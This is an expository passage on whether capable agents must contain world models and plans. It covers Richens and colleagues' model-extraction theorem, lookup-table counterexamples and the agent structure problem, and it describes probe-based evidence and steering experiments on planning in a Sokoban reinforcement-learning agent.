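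Suppose a designer works out the robot's best first step for each of the eleven goals from $k=0$ to $k=10$ and stores these steps in a table, with "right" for the first seven goals and "left" for the last four. An examiner who applies the procedure gets the same estimate as before, 0.65. But the robot only looks up its next step, and nothing in it uses an estimate of how often the door opens.

The designer could extend the table to cover every goal up to a given depth. The table would be enormous but finite, because the environment has finitely many states and there are finitely many such goals. The robot would then meet the definition of a capable agent and contain an accurate world model, although only its designer had done any planning. The robot would have no answer for a deeper goal, but a search program using the extracted model could work one out.

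Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem removes a major motivation for model-free methods like the one Guez and colleagues used. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended a similar approach in 1991, on the grounds that the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that a general agent must acquire information about its environment. But Brooks and the developers of model-free methods mainly wanted to avoid building and consulting explicit models, and the table shows that an agent can still avoid this, at least in principle.

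An agent can have an excellent model and still fail because it plans badly, in which case the extraction procedure may not find the model. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's model is wrong but its choices are close to the best ones according to that model, the procedure recovers the wrong probabilities that the agent treats as true.

These results are still much stronger than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically. A device that always does the same thing could satisfy this requirement.

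### The agent structure problem

A more ambitious theorem would show that good performance requires the whole process, not just the information. Some AI safety researchers ask when a system that behaves like an agent must also be organised like one, which they call the agent structure problem. Their working hypothesis is that such a system has a world model, a way to propose actions and predict their results, and a representation of which results it prefers.

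A stored table is again a counterexample. One response is to limit a policy's size, because a table that covers many situations is usually much longer than a program that computes the same actions.

The limit mustn't be too strict, because a very short program can't perform well at all. It has to leave room for at least one policy with the full structure. The researchers hope to show that, among policies under the limit, those that come close enough to ideal performance for long enough must have at least a certain degree of agent structure. In symbols, they want a function $\epsilon$ such that

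$$\text{structure}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t, \delta, n)$$

for every policy $\pi$ of length at most $n$ whose performance after $t$ steps is within $\delta$ of the ideal. The function should approach zero as the runs get longer and the performance gets closer to ideal.

This isn't yet a precise conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of structure. The choice of environments matters too, because a size limit excludes large tables but not simple rules. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always reaches the end. Only sufficiently varied environments could exclude such rules, and nobody has shown which environments qualify.

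### What robust finite policies have in common

Researchers have proved a much weaker result of this kind for a series of environments, each containing the one before it, so the number of tasks keeps growing. A policy's performance in each environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all starting states and goals. The policy's robustness is how fast this sum grows from one environment to the next.

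A table in this setting has a finite number of entries and one default action for everything else. Suppose it has entries for 1,000 tasks and its default action never succeeds. Its total can't rise above 1,000, however large the environments become. If the default action sometimes succeeds, the total keeps rising, but it is never more than 1,000 above what the default action would achieve alone. A policy that is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action therefore can't be a table.

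The proof then assumes that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the history and goal one symbol at a time, moving from state to state, and the state it ends in determines the action. It can represent a table by following a separate path for each entry and sending every longer input to one default state that loops back to itself. If a policy isn't a table, its automaton must have some other loop. For example, it might alternate between two states as it reads and choose a different action depending on where it stops. Such loops let a small machine treat infinitely many inputs alike because they share a pattern.

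This proves only a little about internal structure from performance alone. A thermostat that turns the heating on after a low reading and off after a high one also has the required loops, but it has no world model and doesn't search.

The assumptions are also restrictive. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't store maps of unlimited size, so the result doesn't cover a planner whose memory grows with its environment. The definition of robustness also ignores constant factors. If a single fixed action succeeds on even 1% of tasks in every environment, its total grows at the same rate as a perfect policy's, so no policy counts as more robust and the result doesn't apply. The proof could avoid this problem by requiring only that a policy's lead over each fixed action grows without limit.

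### Looking for plans inside a Sokoban agent

Performance proves little about planning, so some researchers look inside the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies DRC, the Sokoban network from Guez and colleagues' experiments. DRC had behaved like a planner, but a complicated set of learned rules might have produced the same behaviour.

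They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent is planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

The definition doesn't require a separate world model, so it can apply to a network like DRC. It doesn't apply to the stored table, which forms no plans while it acts.

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent on levels with four boxes in an 8 by 8 grid. They guessed that, for each square, the agent might track the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each value could be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the agent would not make that move again.

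The researchers used linear probes to test whether the network contained this information. A linear probe makes predictions from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and predicted what the agent would later do at that square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 new ones. These probes did far better than probes that received only the visible contents of the square.

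This comparison matters because a probe could compute the answer itself. Richens and colleagues note that with any probe, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or the probe. Bush and colleagues' probes had only 160 adjustable weights each, so they were unlikely to have learned much about Sokoban.

When the researchers drew the predictions for every square on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target.

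They also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate during the wait. This suggests the agent used the extra time to improve its plan, not just to interpret the board.

### Steering the agent with its own plans

An agent's internal numbers could predict its moves without causing them, so Bush and colleagues changed the numbers to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too.

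The researchers designed levels with a short and a long solution, and the agent normally took the short one. In one set, the two solutions differed in the route the agent walked, and in the other, in the route it pushed a box along. They used the probes' weights to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent towards the long one. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each kind.

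| Layer changed | Walking, trained probe | Walking, random probe | Pushing, trained probe | Pushing, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied greatly, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random changes worked fairly well. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. But the trained probes worked much more often in nearly every case, and in the examples shown, the agent's decoded plan changed along with its route.

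They also examined the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This is a correlation, but it makes it more likely that the plans were related to the behaviour.

There is strong evidence that the agent forms plans and that they guide its actions. The evidence is weaker for the second condition, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. It consists mainly of examples in which the agent seemed to reject a bad route, and an agent could also replace a blocked route by following a learned rule about walls. The study still shows much more than Guez and colleagues could from behaviour, because it identifies plans and changes them directly.

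Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a similar agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. The ResNet can't carry a plan from one move to the next, but it could still form one within a single move. Whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains unknown.

### Why this doesn't give a planning score

By changing the agent's third layer, the researchers could redirect its walking 98.8% of the time and its pushing 80.6% of the time. This doesn't mean that the agent plans its walking more than its pushing. None of the percentages in these experiments measures how much an agent plans, because they depend on the levels the researchers designed, which layer they changed and how strongly they changed it.

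Comparing different agents is even harder. The researchers had to guess which concepts the agent would use in its plans, and both concepts they chose depend on Sokoban having squares and boxes. A language model planning a journey has no equivalent grid, so someone would have to choose new concepts and train new probes for it. There is no obvious way to convert the two sets of results into the same units.

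A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because linear probes can find only information that a network stores in a fairly simple form. If the probes predicted one agent's moves well and another's badly, the second agent might plan less, or it might plan just as much but store its plans in a more complicated way.
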